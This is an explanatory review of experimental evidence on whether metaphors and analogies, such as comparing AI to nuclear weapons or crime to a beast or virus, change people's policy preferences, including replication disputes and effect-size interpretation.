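# Do metaphors and analogies change what people think about AI risk? The experimental evidence

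## What a metaphor or analogy frame is and how its effect is measured

People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare them to something more familiar, such as nuclear war, a pandemic, an arms race or Pandora's box. Many advocates, researchers and companies assume that the choice of comparison affects which policies the public supports. Psychologists and political scientists can test that assumption with experiments. Much of their early work was on other subjects, such as crime. Some participants read about crime described as a virus, and others read about it described as a beast. More recent experiments are about AI itself.

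One of the best-known comparisons is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the San Francisco non-profit published in May 2023. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority", like other dangers to society as a whole, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Read literally, the sentence compares the dangers only in how much priority they deserve, not in how they spread or whether anyone could control them. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He argued that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needs the same level of effort. He also argued that the public paid no attention to pandemics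 before COVID-19, so governments should set up institutions for AI before the danger arrives. Fox News covered the statement under the headline *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*.

The nuclear comparison was still common in 2026. In August the historian Timothy Garton Ash used it in the title of an essay, *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026). A month later, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth (2026) recommended using Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons to guide thinking about AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judged that the comparison had "won out" over its rivals, and worried about how it was shaping policy.

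Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, collected 55 metaphors and analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, first published in 2023. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave, a child of humanity), what people use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a cause of global catastrophe). He also noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. For nuclear weapons, the entry lists geopolitical effects, races between states and proliferation; for AI as a product, it lists procurement and product safety rules. His tables omit Pandora's box, although it is a common comparison. Research on AI metaphors has grown quickly since then. The blog Making Science Public (2025) counted dozens of new papers little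 more than a year after compiling its own list in August 2024. A catalogue like Maas's records what a comparison could lead people to think, but it doesn't test whether the comparison has that effect.

### Metaphor, analogy and frame

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, usually without arguing that the two are alike. "Crime is a virus" is a metaphor. So is "the AI arms race", which people can use without noticing that they are comparing anything. An explicit analogy is a stated comparison used as an argument, for example that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate nuclear material. Maas defines the two terms separately but uses them more or less interchangeably, because cognitive science suggests that people process both in similar ways. The distinction matters more for persuasion, because people can answer an explicit analogy by saying that AI is not uranium,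 but a metaphor gives them no stated argument to answer. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws a related distinction between analogies that give people ideas and analogies offered as justification, but warns that the two roles are hard to separate completely.

In an analogy, the source is the familiar thing and the target is the thing the speaker wants to explain. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of a plumbing system (the source) and an electric circuit (the target). According to *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), two things are analogous when the same system of relations holds in both. The parts need not look alike. A wire is nothing like a pipe, but current depends on voltage roughly as the flow of water depends on pressure.

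Once people see the shared relations, they can carry a further belief from the source to the target. For example, people who see crime as a virus may conclude that a city should treat its crime, because doctors treat viruses. Such a conclusion is called an entailment. The comparison makes it easy to reach, but it can be wrong, unlike an entailment in logic, which must be true if the premises are.

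Uranium and computer chips are a good example. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody can train an advanced AI model without large numbers of advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count this as a real similarity, and its entailment is that governments could restrain AI by controlling chips. Hatz (2025) reviews this proposal in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and notes that the similarity has limits. Chips don't give off radiation that inspectors could detect. Also, once a developer has trained a model, others can copy its weights, the numbers that make it work, and there is no direct parallel to this with bombs.

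A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) quotes the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who described framing as making selected parts of a situation "more salient" in a text to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause or its remedy. Many frames involve no metaphor. For example, shoppers rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Metaphors and analogies are frames because they also emphasize some parts of a situation over others. Comparing AI to nuclear technology emphasizes catastrophe and rivalry between states, and draws attention away from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology developed mostly by private companies.

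### One source, opposed policies

Suppose a person accepts that AI is like nuclear weapons. What should they now want governments to do? Politicians and researchers have drawn at least these conclusions:

- Inspections. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed a counterpart for AI to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.
- Treaties. Some researchers have adapted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, into proposals that a few states hold advanced AI, accept norms on its use and share the benefits.
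- State control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the commission that regulates American nuclear power plants. Others have revived a far more drastic idea from the 1940s, an international body with a monopoly on all dangerous work.
- A race to build first. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
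- Deterrence. Hendrycks and co-authors argued in 2025 that rival powers could hold one another back from seizing dominance through superintelligent AI, because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.

People have used the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons to support nearly opposite policies, such as a treaty that restrains every country and a crash programme to get ahead of one of them. Hendrycks used it to argue for cooperation in 2023 and for deterrence two years later. Writers also disagree about what to learn from the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. Among the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, some treat the plan as proof that governments can seriously consider bold controls, and others as a warning against any plan that rivals will see as locking in one country's lead. Most scholars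 in the review also reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, since AI is not a specific weapon, though they accept that military uses of AI could lead to an arms race.

This makes the nuclear comparison awkward to test. If it moves half the participants towards supporting a treaty and half towards supporting a race, survey support for "government action on AI" could rise in both groups, while average support for slowing development could stay the same. An experimenter has to decide in advance which entailment to measure.

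### What an experiment compares

Surveys of the metaphors people already use can show how those metaphors relate to opinions about AI, but not whether they change them. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…", and grouped the answers into 20 dominant metaphors. People who likened AI to a thief tended to trust it less. Together, the metaphors and their measured warmth, competence and human likeness accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in trust. But people may choose the word "thief" because they already distrust AI, or something else, such as a bad experience at work, may lead to both the metaphor and the distrust.

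Random assignment removes this problem. The researcher assigns texts to people by chance, so the groups differ only by chance before reading, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference. Many message tests, which show people different messages and compare their reactions, use random assignment, but some do not. In a dial test, for instance, participants rate a script moment by moment as they hear it. The ratings show which lines people like, but without a comparison group they cannot show whether any line changed people's minds.

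The conclusions an experiment supports also depend on what the comparison group reads. Some studies compare one metaphor with another. Flusberg and colleagues describe work in which David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz gave participants a story about a man with cancer who faced either a "battle" or a "journey". Readers of the battle version agreed more with fatalistic statements, such as that people who are meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do. The choice of metaphor therefore affected their answers, but with only these two groups, we can't tell whether the battle made readers more fatalistic, the journey made them less so, or both.

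A literal control group reads the same content without the metaphor, so any difference between the groups is due to the metaphor. In an experiment on grammar, for example, participants who read that girls do "just as well as boys" at maths tended to infer that boys had more natural talent. Swapping girls and boys in the sentence reversed the inference, and a neutral version, in which girls and boys "do equally well", removed it. Good literal controls are harder to write for AI metaphors. A passage comparing AI to nuclear war also brings up mass death, and if the control leaves that out, the study cannot separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of mentioning mass death. If the nuclear passage also recommends inspections, the control has to recommend them too.

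An empty control group reads nothing. Comparing this group with one that read a message shows how much the whole message changed people's views, which is often what a campaign wants to know. This cannot show that the metaphor or analogy caused the change, because the message also conveyed facts, a tone and perhaps a recommendation.

### Reading the size of an effect

The plainest measure is a difference in percentage points. If 50 percent of one group and 55 percent of another support a law, the difference is 5 points. Many studies ask for answers on a scale instead, and scales vary in length. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The result is the standardised effect, d:

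d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Other studies report a correlation, r, between the text a person read (coded 0 or 1) and the answer they gave. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. When the two groups are of equal size, the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For small effects, the denominator is almost 1, so d is about twice r. Comparing an r directly with a d can therefore rank effects in the wrong order. Flusberg and colleagues cite three meta-analyses of metaphorical messages, each pooling the results of many studies. Two report r = 0.07 and r = 0.09, and the third reports d = 0.11. The third figure is the largest as reported, but the first two convert to d = 0.14 and d = 0.18, so the third effect is actually the smallest.

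You can also roughly convert d back to percentage points. When opinion is near an even split, a d of 0.1 corresponds to about 4 points, because many people are close to the dividing line and a small shift moves some of them across it. Fewer people are near the line when opinion is lopsided, so if only 10 percent support a policy, the same d adds about 2 points.

In an invented example, a researcher randomly assigns 4,000 people to four groups of 1,000 and asks how strongly, from 0 to 100, they support requiring developers to get a licence before training the largest AI models. One group first reads a passage comparing AI to nuclear weapons and averages 58. Another first reads a passage comparing AI to electricity and averages 53. The literal control group averages 55 and the empty control group averages 50. The standard deviation is 25.

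| Nuclear passage compared with | Difference in averages | d | r | Percentage points, near an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity passage | 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | about 8 |
| Literal control | 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | about 5 |
| Empty control | 8 | 0.32 | 0.16 | about 13 |

The nuclear message raised support by 13 points, but only about 5 of those came from the nuclear comparison. The rest came from the plain facts, which also raised support in the literal control. Relative to that control, the nuclear passage raised support by 3 on the scale and the electricity passage lowered it by 2, and these two effects make up the gap between the comparisons.

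All of these figures are subject to sampling error. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval around the d of 0.12 is roughly 0.03 to 0.21. With 100 in each, it would be about −0.16 to 0.40, so a small study could easily miss a real effect of this size or overestimate it several times over.

Most such experiments also question people minutes after a single reading and show them no opposing argument. Outside the survey, people encounter counter-frames (opposing frames or rebuttals presented with or after the first frame) and party cues (information about which party or politician supports a position). Researchers can add either to an experiment, or question the same people again weeks later.

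Researchers disagree about what these experiments show. Some think metaphors influence policy preferences because people carry conclusions over from the source to the target. Sceptics think the effect is weak or an artefact of how the studies were designed. Others think the harm described in a message, such as extinction or job loss, matters more than the comparison.

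## The case that metaphors shift policy preferences

In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people reason about abstract subjects in terms of more concrete ones. If they are right, metaphors affect people's conclusions as well as their choice of words. Crime is a good subject for testing this idea because people already use several metaphors for it, such as criminals preying on victims and crime plaguing neighbourhoods.

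In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) pointed to cases in which crime policy seemed to follow a metaphor. Ronald Reagan declared a war on drugs in the 1980s, and longer sentences for drug crime came with it. In Chicago, an epidemiologist ran a crime-prevention programme modelled on efforts against AIDS and tuberculosis, to stop crime from spreading from person to person. But the policy preference may come before the metaphor, since a president who already wants long sentences has a reason to use the word "war".

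### The city of Addison

Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and slow its spread, for example with a vaccine, better hygiene and public education, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and cage or kill it. They therefore predicted that people who read about crime described as a virus would favour social reform, and that people who read about crime described as a beast would favour police and prisons.

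In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report about crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version described crime as "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other as a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same statistics, with reported crimes rising from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote in their own words what Addison needed to do to reduce crime.

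Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties, new jails) and reform (looking for root causes, fixing the economy, improving schools or healthcare). They put mixed answers in the category with more suggestions and split ties equally. The researchers dropped 30 answers that made no suggestion. Among the remaining answers, 74 percent in the beast group and 56 percent in the virus group favoured enforcement, a gap of 18 points, or a d of about 0.36.

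In the second experiment, the two versions of the report differed by only one word. One opened with "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and the other replaced "beast" with "virus". Among 253 American native English speakers recruited online, 71 percent of the beast group and 54 percent of the virus group favoured enforcement.

Nearly a third of the answers proposed only more police, which is ambiguous because officers can also deter crime, educate young people and act as role models. The researchers had anticipated this and also asked about the role of a police officer in Addison. They moved an answer to the reform category if the person saw the police mainly as a deterrent. This correction widened the gap to 22 points, with 59 percent of the beast group and 37 percent of the virus group favouring enforcement.

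### From the metaphor to the policy

To explain why one word would make so much difference, Thibodeau and Boroditsky drew on the account of analogy that Dedre Gentner and others had developed. On this account, a reader of "crime is a beast" notices that beasts and criminals both attack residents, then matches criminals to the beast and residents to its prey. The reader already knows how to deal with a dangerous animal, so they apply that solution to crime, replacing each part with its counterpart.

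| | Crime as a beast | Crime as a virus |
|---|---|---|
| The city's residents are like | prey | people at risk of infection |
| Solution in the source | hunt the animal, then cage or kill it | find the cause, vaccinate, teach people to avoid infection |
| Solution carried over to crime | more police, more arrests, longer sentences | less poverty, better schools, help for those at risk |

The crime report doesn't recommend any of these policies, so readers have to get from the metaphor to a policy themselves. The metaphor can also affect how they understand the rest of the text. When they read that the city's "defense systems have weakened", for example, readers with a virus in mind may think of a failing immune system, while readers with a beast in mind may think of missing guards. People who encounter enough metaphors of the same kind may also remember the comparison and reuse it when they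 think about crime.

This account depends on people agreeing about how to deal with the thing a problem is compared to. All 28 people in the preliminary survey gave the expected kind of answer for the beast or the virus, but people disagree about how to deal with nuclear weapons.

A simpler explanation for the results is that the word "beast" might bring hunting and cages to mind whether or not it describes crime, and these thoughts might influence people's answers. The third experiment tested this by asking participants for a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before they read the report without a metaphor ("Crime is ravaging the city of Addison"). Among the 235 participants left after one exclusion, 64 percent of the beast group and 65 percent of the virus group favoured enforcement, so the word alone made no difference.

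The third experiment also gives a rough idea of which metaphor had more effect. After the same correction for answers about the police, about half of each group favoured enforcement. In the second experiment, support for enforcement was about 9 points higher than that with the beast metaphor and about 13 points lower with the virus metaphor. But participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, and none of the five experiments had a control group that read a text without a metaphor.

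In the fourth experiment, 178 people imagined that Addison had asked for their advice and chose one subject to investigate from a list of schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police, and prisons. Forty percent of the beast group chose police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. Reform was more popular overall than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because the list reminded people of options they would not have thought of, but the gap remained. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that a metaphor's effect could grow over time if people keep looking for information that fits it. They didn't test this, since participants chose a subject but never received information about it.

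The fifth experiment repeated the fourth but moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the last. The effect disappeared, with 31 percent of the beast group and 36 percent of the virus group choosing police or prisons, a difference well within chance. If metaphors work by leaving an idea fresh in people's minds, the move should have made the effect stronger. The result fits the idea that a metaphor shapes how people understand what they read next. A writer who saves a comparison for the final line may therefore get little from it.

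### Choosing from a list of policies

An open-ended question may only measure which solution comes to mind first. Voters usually choose between other people's proposals, and they might abandon their first thought once they see the alternatives. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore had people choose from a fixed set of options.

They first checked that people could work out what the metaphors implied when asked directly. The 226 participants read that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, then guessed which programme each official supported. Fifty-seven percent matched both officials to the expected kind of programme, while random guessing would have produced 33 percent.

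The three main experiments used the one-word version of the report and had 939 participants in total. Participants ranked policies such as more street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform, and welfare programmes with new jobs. Forty-two percent of those who read the beast version put an enforcement policy first, compared with 31 percent of those who read the virus version. This 11-point gap (d of about 0.23) is smaller than in most of the earlier experiments, but it was consistent across the three, at 10, 13 and 11 points.

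Overall support for enforcement varied much more: it was 19 percent in the first of the three experiments, 76 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third. Part of the reason is that the second and third added neighbourhood watch programmes, which the researchers counted as enforcement even though independent raters placed them only slightly on that side. This can't explain the difference between 76 and 39 percent, because those two experiments offered the same five options. The metaphor's effect held up despite these swings, which is a point in its favour, but the swings were several times larger than the effect.

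A 2014 follow-up by Gerard Steen and colleagues, *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, did not find the effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, which replicated the effect with new data.

### Whether people notice the metaphor

In the 2011 experiments, the researchers asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most. Only 3, 7, 15 and 10 percent picked the metaphor in the four experiments that contained one. Most pointed to the crime statistics, although these were the same in both versions. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out everyone who had named the metaphor.

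Some participants may have known that the metaphor influenced them but preferred to cite statistics because it sounded more rational. So in two of the 2013 experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested memory. They showed participants the first sentence with a blank where "beast" or "virus" had been and asked them to fill it in. Forty-seven percent remembered the word or something close to it, such as "plague" for "virus". The metaphor had about the same effect whether or not participants remembered it. Fifty-four percent of those who remembered it and 56 percent of those who didn't had chosen a policy that matched it, compared with about 50 percent if the metaphor had no effect.

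So a metaphor can affect people's choices even if they don't remember it. They may still need to notice it, since someone can notice a word, draw a conclusion from it and forget it a few minutes later. Even so, people can't argue against a comparison they have forgotten, and few of these participants seemed to think there was anything to argue against.

### The comparison with party differences

The best-known claim from the 2011 experiments is that a single metaphor made more difference to people's answers than their political party did. In the second and fourth experiments, the share of answers favouring enforcement differed by 18 to 22 percentage points between the beast and virus groups. It differed by about 8 points between Republicans (48 percent) and Democrats and Independents (40 percent).

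This comparison favors the metaphor effect, because the party gap comes from all four online experiments and the metaphor gap comes only from the two in which the framing had an effect. The 2013 results also show the opposite pattern, with a party gap of more than 20 points, about twice the size of the metaphor gap. Fifty-five percent of Republicans put an enforcement policy first, compared with 33 percent of Independents and 32 percent of Democrats.

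The metaphors' effect also varied by political party. In the 2013 experiments, reading about a beast made Democrats 12 points more likely to choose enforcement and Independents 13 points more likely, but Republicans 3 points less likely. The experiments included only 155 Republicans, too few to establish the difference, but it became statistically significant when the researchers added data from two of the 2011 experiments.

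Thibodeau and Boroditsky thought that people of either party probably resist framing on issues where they already have a firm position. They doubted that Republicans resist framing in general, citing an earlier study in which Republicans were much more likely to support a carbon-reduction programme when researchers called its cost an "offset" instead of a "tax", while Democrats supported it either way. If Thibodeau and Boroditsky are right, a metaphor for AI should have the most effect on people who haven't yet made up their minds.

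### Cancer

In *The war on prevention* (2014), David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz tested a less obvious prediction of the mapping account, that a metaphor can make a good solution less appealing if the solution doesn't fit the metaphor's source. Health campaigns often describe cancer as an enemy to motivate people to fight it. But much of cancer prevention means limiting things like alcohol, red meat and fatty food, and people don't usually associate fighting an enemy with self-restraint. Hauser and Schwarz therefore predicted that enemy metaphors would make people less willing to limit these things.

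In the first experiment that Hauser (2017) describes in *Meaning and the Situated Mind*, 64 people listed what they would do to prevent cancer. Those who read about cancer's "hostile" growth and "invasive" spread listed fewer limits on their own behaviour than those who read the same text without these words (d = 0.66). However, the sample was small, and the question differed between the groups. One group listed ways to "fight against" cancer and the other ways to "reduce" their risk, and the word "reduce" may itself suggest cutting down.

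In the second and better experiment, 313 participants read one of three texts about colorectal cancer and then answered the same questions. One text described "an enemy uprising" of abnormal cells, another described an imbalance, and a literal control used neither metaphor. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average intention to limit risky behaviour was 3.69 in the enemy group and 4.17 in the control group (d = 0.29). The enemy metaphor didn't make people any more willing to eat vegetables, go for screening or accept treatment. Because it included a literal control, this experiment is clearer evidence than the Addison experiments that a particular metaphor had an effect.

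A third experiment, with 176 students, found a similar drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tested a remedy by telling people that eating and drinking such things weakened the body's ability to "fight" cancer. This made those who had read the enemy text more willing to limit them, but only as willing as people who had read no metaphors.

Some proposals for AI are also limits, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a pause in development. An enemy metaphor could make these less appealing even while making AI seem more dangerous.

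Hauser and Schwarz (2019), in *The War on Prevention II*, reported four more studies, in which participants read about someone else's cancer. Calling it a battle made the treatment seem harder than calling it a journey or using no metaphor. The pooled effect was d = 0.23, although only two of the four studies found a significant difference. In one of the four, which compared a battle with a journey, battle readers also gave more fatalistic answers, averaging 2.53 on a five-point scale compared with 2.24 for journey readers (d of about 0.33). More people had dropped out of the battle group before this question (19 percent, compared with 11 percent), so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

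The battle metaphor also failed to produce the benefit its supporters expect. In the last study, 33 percent of people who read the battle metaphor and 30 percent of those who read the journey metaphor gave answers suggesting they would delay seeing a doctor about a worrying symptom.

### Immigration and climate change

The immigration research is closer to policy. Describing a nation as a body casts immigrants as foreign matter entering it, which implies that they should be kept out. Hauser summarises a 2009 study by Landau, Sullivan and Greenberg, which found that describing America as a body hardened Americans' attitudes to immigration when they felt threatened by physical contamination. This supports the mapping account, because it suggests that people carried their feelings about germs over to immigrants. Research on skin cancer found a similar pattern. Hauser and Schwarz note that pamphlets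 describing the sun as hostile made people more willing to wear sunblock, particularly if they feared hostility.

Stephen Flusberg, Thibodeau and Teenie Matlock compared two common political metaphors in writing about climate change. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, 3,000 Americans read a short fictional news article about either a "war" or a "race" against climate change. The country sought to "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and to "go after" it in the race version. People who read the war version saw climate change as more urgent and riskier than those who read the race version. They also agreed more with the scientific evidence and were more willing to change their own behaviour. People who read a version with neither metaphor tended to fall in between, so the effect of each relative to plain language was smaller than the difference between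 the two metaphors.

The researchers explained this result partly through emotion, because war reminds people of death, destruction and the consequences of losing. In the climate study, the war metaphor made people more willing to act in general. They explained the Addison result somewhat differently, saying that the beast and the virus suggested different solutions to the same problem. Research on flu is also hard to explain by mapping alone. Hauser and Schwarz cite a study in which health information that described flu as a beast, a riot, an army or a weed made people more willing to get a vaccine. These sources have little in common except that they are unpleasant and people want to stop them.

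However, stronger emotions don't always change people's minds. Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America* describes a later study in which war metaphors for climate change made both Democrats and Republicans more anxious, especially Republicans. But mainly Democrats changed their attitudes and became more willing to act.

### When metaphors should have no effect

People who hold this view accept that some metaphors fail. Flusberg and colleagues conclude that framing is powerful but its effects are "not inevitable", since people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others. Hauser and Schwarz list three reasons a metaphor might fail: people may not find it apt, the conclusion it suggests may not seem to apply to the problem, or they may already think about the subject that way. For the third reason, comparing AI to nuclear weapons should have little effect on someone who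 already makes the comparison.

These conditions are plausible, but they make the view harder to refute. After almost any experiment that finds no effect, a supporter could argue that the metaphor wasn't apt or was already too familiar. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure beforehand how apt and familiar people find a metaphor, and use those ratings to predict which people it will influence.

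## The case that the effect is weak or comes from the study design

Sceptics think a metaphor might fail simply because changing one word in a news report makes little or no difference to which policies people support. Some also suspect that the differences in the Addison experiments depended on how the researchers designed them and sorted the answers. They have tested this mainly by repeating the experiments.

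### What a missing control leaves open

The Addison experiments had no literal control. In the second one, 71 percent of the beast group and 54 percent of the virus group initially counted as favouring enforcement, and what this means depends on how people would have answered after reading a plain report:

- If 54 percent would have favoured enforcement anyway, the beast metaphor caused the whole difference.
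- If 71 percent would have, the virus metaphor caused it.
- If the figure is about 62 percent, each metaphor moved people by a similar amount, in opposite directions.
- If it is 80 percent, both metaphors reduced support for enforcement, and the virus metaphor reduced it more.

The 17-point gap is still evidence that the wording mattered, but it doesn't show whether calling crime a beast raises support for policing, lowers it or has no effect.

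*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, the 2014 follow-up by Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers, raised two more problems. First, the rest of the report contains metaphors that fit both a virus and a beast, such as "in good shape" and "regain its strength", and a single word at the start might have no effect without them. Second, nobody had asked participants what they thought before they read the report, so the results couldn't show which way either group's views had changed.

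### Crime as a plain problem

Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that addressed all three points. Some participants read that crime was a beast or a virus, and others read that "Crime is a problem". Within each group, some read the original report and others read a version with plain phrases instead of the supporting metaphors, such as "secure" for "in good shape". Everyone then ranked five policies from the 2013 experiments. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 2 by counting the enforcement policies among their top two choices. In the first two experiments, participants also ranked the policies before reading.

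| Experiment | Participants | Average before reading | After "problem" | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Netherlands) | 253 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2 (United States) | 259 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 3 (United States) | 252 | not asked | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 4 (United States) | 1,026 | not asked | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

The metaphor made no significant difference in any of the four. The beast and virus groups' scores never differed by more than 0.04, and the beast group never scored higher. Removing the supporting metaphors made no significant difference either.

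Each new experiment was designed to address an objection to the earlier ones. The first was in Dutch and about the real city of Almere, so the second returned to English and the city of Addison. The third dropped the questions participants had answered before reading, in case these had influenced their later answers. The first three each had about a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small one, so the fourth used about four times as many participants.

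Scores rose after people read about crime, whichever version they read, so Steen and colleagues proposed that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement, with or without a metaphor. This fits other research in which coverage of crime made people more afraid of it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later objected that people who answer the same question twice may change their answer because they think the researchers expect it. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the third experiment answered only once and still averaged 1.10, close to the after-reading score in the second experiment.

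However, the first question was about crime in the country's top ten cities, while the second was about one city where crime was rising fast. People may want more policing for a city in that situation without having changed their general views. The choice of policies may also have favoured enforcement, since Steen and colleagues counted three of the five as enforcement.

### More metaphors, and another language

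*The value of deliberate metaphor* (Reijnierse, 2017) describes two experiments, first published in a journal in 2015, that tested whether several metaphors change people's minds more than one does. Participants read a short news report in which the mayor of Addison talked about crime. Depending on the version, between zero and four of the mayor's sentences contained metaphors. One experiment used words that fitted only a comparison of crime to a virus, such as "symptom" and "cure", and the other used words that fitted only a comparison to a beast, such as "prey on". Participants then rated how effective four enforcement policies and four reform policies would be, on a scale from 1 to 7. In an earlier check, 49 people had distinguished clearly between the two kinds of policy.

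In the beast experiment (361 participants), the average rating of the enforcement policies was 4.69 without metaphors and 5.13 with four metaphorical sentences (d of about 0.35). In the virus experiment (354 participants), the average rating of the reform policies was 5.25 without metaphors and 5.52 with four (d of about 0.27). Neither experiment found a significant difference among its five groups (p = 0.14 for beast and 0.35 for virus). Accounting for political party brought the beast result closer to significance, at p = 0.07.

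These results are weak evidence either way on whether there is an effect. Each group had only about 70 people, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect. The confidence interval around the beast metaphor's d of 0.35 runs from about 0.03 to 0.68. The main test was for any difference among the five groups, although the prediction was that ratings would rise with the number of metaphors.

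Reijnierse also saw a possible trend in the virus experiment, with ratings of the enforcement policies falling as the number of metaphorical sentences rose. But the fall wasn't steady, as the averages from zero to four sentences were 4.57, 4.94, 4.97, 4.50 and 4.77. Reijnierse more usefully suggests that the policies may not have fitted the virus metaphor well. When a dangerous virus appears, the authorities first try to stop it from spreading, and better schools or more jobs wouldn't do that quickly.

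*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) repeated the first Addison experiment, including its open question about what the city should do. The final sample was 115 German speakers, all students or graduates. Half read a metaphor ("crime is a virus") and half read a simile ("crime is like a virus"), but the choice of wording made no overall difference.

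Among the answers that clearly favoured one approach, 43 percent in the beast group and 24 percent in the virus group favoured enforcement. This 19-point gap is almost the same as the 18 points in the original experiment. But another 30 answers, about a quarter of the total, mentioned enforcement and reform equally often. The original procedure was to split such answers between the two categories. Christmann and Göhring left them out because there were so many that splitting them would have blurred the difference. When they did split them, the gap shrank to about 13 points and was no longer significant.

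Even without the mixed answers, the result was significant (p = 0.034) only in a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The replication, which Christmann and Göhring called successful, points the same way as the original but adds little certainty because it had so few participants. The beast metaphor may also have been a poor test in German, since a separate group of 30 students found it less common and less apt than the virus metaphor.

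### How one policy reversed the result

*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply to Steen and colleagues, focused on one of the five policies, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach", which both teams had counted as enforcement. In 2014, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 242 people to rate each policy from 0 (completely reform) to 100 (completely enforcement). Neighbourhood watch averaged 37, compared with 59 in their 2011 survey. Ratings of the other four policies had not changed significantly, and street patrols stayed at 87. The same people also matched neighbourhood watch to the virus metaphor more often than to the beast metaphor.

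Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran a new experiment with 526 people, using the original report and all five policies. They combined the results with answers from 350 people in Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment who had read the original report with one of the two metaphors.

| First choice | Beast group (423 people) | Virus group (453 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Street patrols | 28.4% | 23.6% |
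| Longer prison sentences | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Neighbourhood watch and outreach | 20.3% | 31.6% |
| Education and after-school programmes | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Welfare programmes and jobs | 23.9% | 17.9% |
| **All enforcement, counting neighbourhood watch** | 54.4% | 61.1% |
| **All enforcement, not counting neighbourhood watch** | 34.0% | 29.6% |

The same answers give opposite results depending on how neighbourhood watch is classified. If it counts as reform, the beast group favoured enforcement more, but if it counts as enforcement, the virus group did, which reverses the original result.

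Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the effect was still there and that outdated coding had hidden it. They were right that the coding mattered and right to look at all five policies separately, because the two groups' choices differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.003). But neighbourhood watch was the only individual policy with a significant difference. Among people who chose one of the other four, 43 percent of each group chose enforcement. Welfare and jobs, which the raters had placed furthest towards reform, was more popular in the beast group. That difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the beast metaphor made people think of locking criminals up.

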